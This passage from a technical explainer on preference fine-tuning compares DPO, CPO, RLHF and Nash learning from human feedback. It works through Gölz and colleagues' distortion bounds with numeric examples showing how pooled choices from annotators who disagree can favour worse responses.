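CPO's lead is much larger here. In the first row it is about 0.60 in log-odds, so CPO would have to use 12 more nats of KL than DPO to cancel it at a penalty of 0.05 per nat. This is good evidence that CPO recovers better from a poor reference when the KL penalty is small. We can't tell whether DPO fell below these references, because Yang and colleagues don't report the references' win rates. They also used a newer judge than in the main experiment, so the drop in DPO's win rate from 25.1% isn't a fair measure of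 the damage from a poor reference.

A developer in this situation would see the loss fall and the margins rise while the model still gave many rejected responses a higher probability than the preferred ones. They should first check whether the net gain is positive and whether people like the model's own responses. If so, the reversed pairs need no correction. If progress is too small given the weight they have chosen to put on KL, they could try a lower β, longer training or CPO. Fine-tuning the reference on the preferred responses first may help more, although the net gain then depends on whether KL is measured from the old reference or the new one.

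### Annotators who disagree

In the model that Gölz and colleagues use, where each person has a separate Bradley-Terry model, utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the true reward is the average utility over people. Person i prefers response y_1 to y_2 with probability

σ(k × [u_i(y_1) − u_i(y_2)])

where k measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. Gölz and colleagues write β for this number, but it describes people and has nothing to do with the training beta or the price of KL. In terms of the noise scale s used earlier, k is 1/s. If someone would choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, k is about 4.6.

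They evaluate a method by its distortion, the worst-case value, with unlimited comparisons, of the ratio

(best average utility of any policy within the KL budget) / (average utility of the method's policy)

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means the method achieved a third of what was possible at that distance from the reference. The comparison is with the best policy, so a method with high distortion can still improve on the reference.

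#### When pooled choices favour the wrong response

The problem arises because the sigmoid flattens. A person who strongly prefers one response can choose it at most 100% of the time, so a very strong preference affects the data little more than a moderately strong one. Suppose k is 5, and 15% of people give B a utility of 1 and A a utility of 0. The other 85% give A a utility of 0.1 and B a utility of 0. B's average utility is 0.065 higher than A's, but A wins 53% of comparisons.

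If the reference gives each response 50%, ideal DPO with a training beta of 0.1 raises A to 77%. Average utility falls by 0.017 at a KL of 0.15 nats, so DPO does worse than the reference for any non-negative KL penalty coefficient. More comparisons would only make the 53% estimate more precise. Two-stage RLHF would produce the same loss, because its reward model would learn from the same pooled choices.

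#### The example behind the exponential bound

Unequal numbers of comparisons can make the loss much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in k, using a case with a small minority, a large majority and three kinds of response. At k = 5, the minority is 6.3% of the population:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority's utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority's utility | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
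| Average utility | 0.187 | 0.063 | 0.937 |
| Share of comparisons won against C | 4.8% | 6.9% | – |
| Reference probability | about 50% | about 50% | almost 0 |

C is the best response by far, but the reference policy almost never produces it, and making it common would exceed the KL budget, so the only useful choice is between A and B. A has three times the average utility of B and would win 69% of direct comparisons with B, but nearly all the comparisons in the dataset involve C. B beats C more often than A does because the minority strongly prefers B to C. A single reward function fitted to these data therefore ranks B above A.

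RLHF then puts almost all its probability on B, while the best policy within the budget puts almost all of it on A. The best policy's average utility is about e^k / (10k) times RLHF's, a ratio of 3 at k = 5 and 220 at k = 10. The ratio grows exponentially because the minority shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−k), while A's utility for the majority shrinks only as 1/k. At the more plausible k of 4.6, the ratio in this example is only about 2.2.

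In this example, DPO can leave the policy with lower average utility than its reference, which distortion alone doesn't show. Suppose the reference gives C one chance in a million and ideal DPO uses a training beta of 0.5. B's probability rises to 68%, and average utility falls from 0.125 to 0.103 at a KL of 0.07 nats. A much lower beta would make C dominant, raising average utility to about 0.94 at a KL of about 14 nats. That policy beats the reference if the KL penalty is below about 0.06 utility per nat, so moderate training can be worse than either keeping the reference or moving much further from it.

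#### What the result implies for DPO

The exponential bound is a theorem about RLHF, but Gölz and colleagues show that it also applies to DPO in their setting. The usual derivation still works on pooled choices, so ideal DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF when λ equals the training beta. The result describes the best possible DPO run in the worst case and doesn't measure how much language models lose in practice.

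Their example depends on the comparisons coming from a very different distribution than the reference. They leave open how bad RLHF can be within a KL budget when the pairs come from the reference. In the three-response example, pairs from the reference would nearly always compare A with B, and DPO would correctly favour A. Drawing pairs from the reference would not help in the two-response example, because there is only one pair to compare.

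An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy within the KL budget. It doesn't fit a single reward function, so it compares A with B directly and chooses A in the three-response example. Its distortion is at most

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This bound is about 2.3 at k = 4.6, and Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a smaller one when each person makes only one comparison. NLHF still favours A in the two-response example, because the data don't show that the minority feels more strongly. Its guarantee also doesn't prevent a loss relative to the reference policy.

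#### Detecting and reducing the loss

A developer might see good win rates while some users become much less satisfied. Repeated comparisons help distinguish disagreement between users from noise. If each person is fairly consistent but different people reliably choose different responses, a single reward function describes the data poorly. A reward model trained on the pooled choices won't reveal the problem, because it makes the same error as DPO. A better check is to have a sample of users rate responses from both policies on a common scale, then calculate the net gain for each group as well as the average.

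Ratings of how strongly people prefer a response can also improve the training data, if different people use the scale in similar ways. Several comparisons from the same person help too, because the developer can then estimate that person's preferences separately. If groups of users want different responses and the developer can tell which group a user belongs to, adding the group to the prompt lets DPO learn a different reward for each group.
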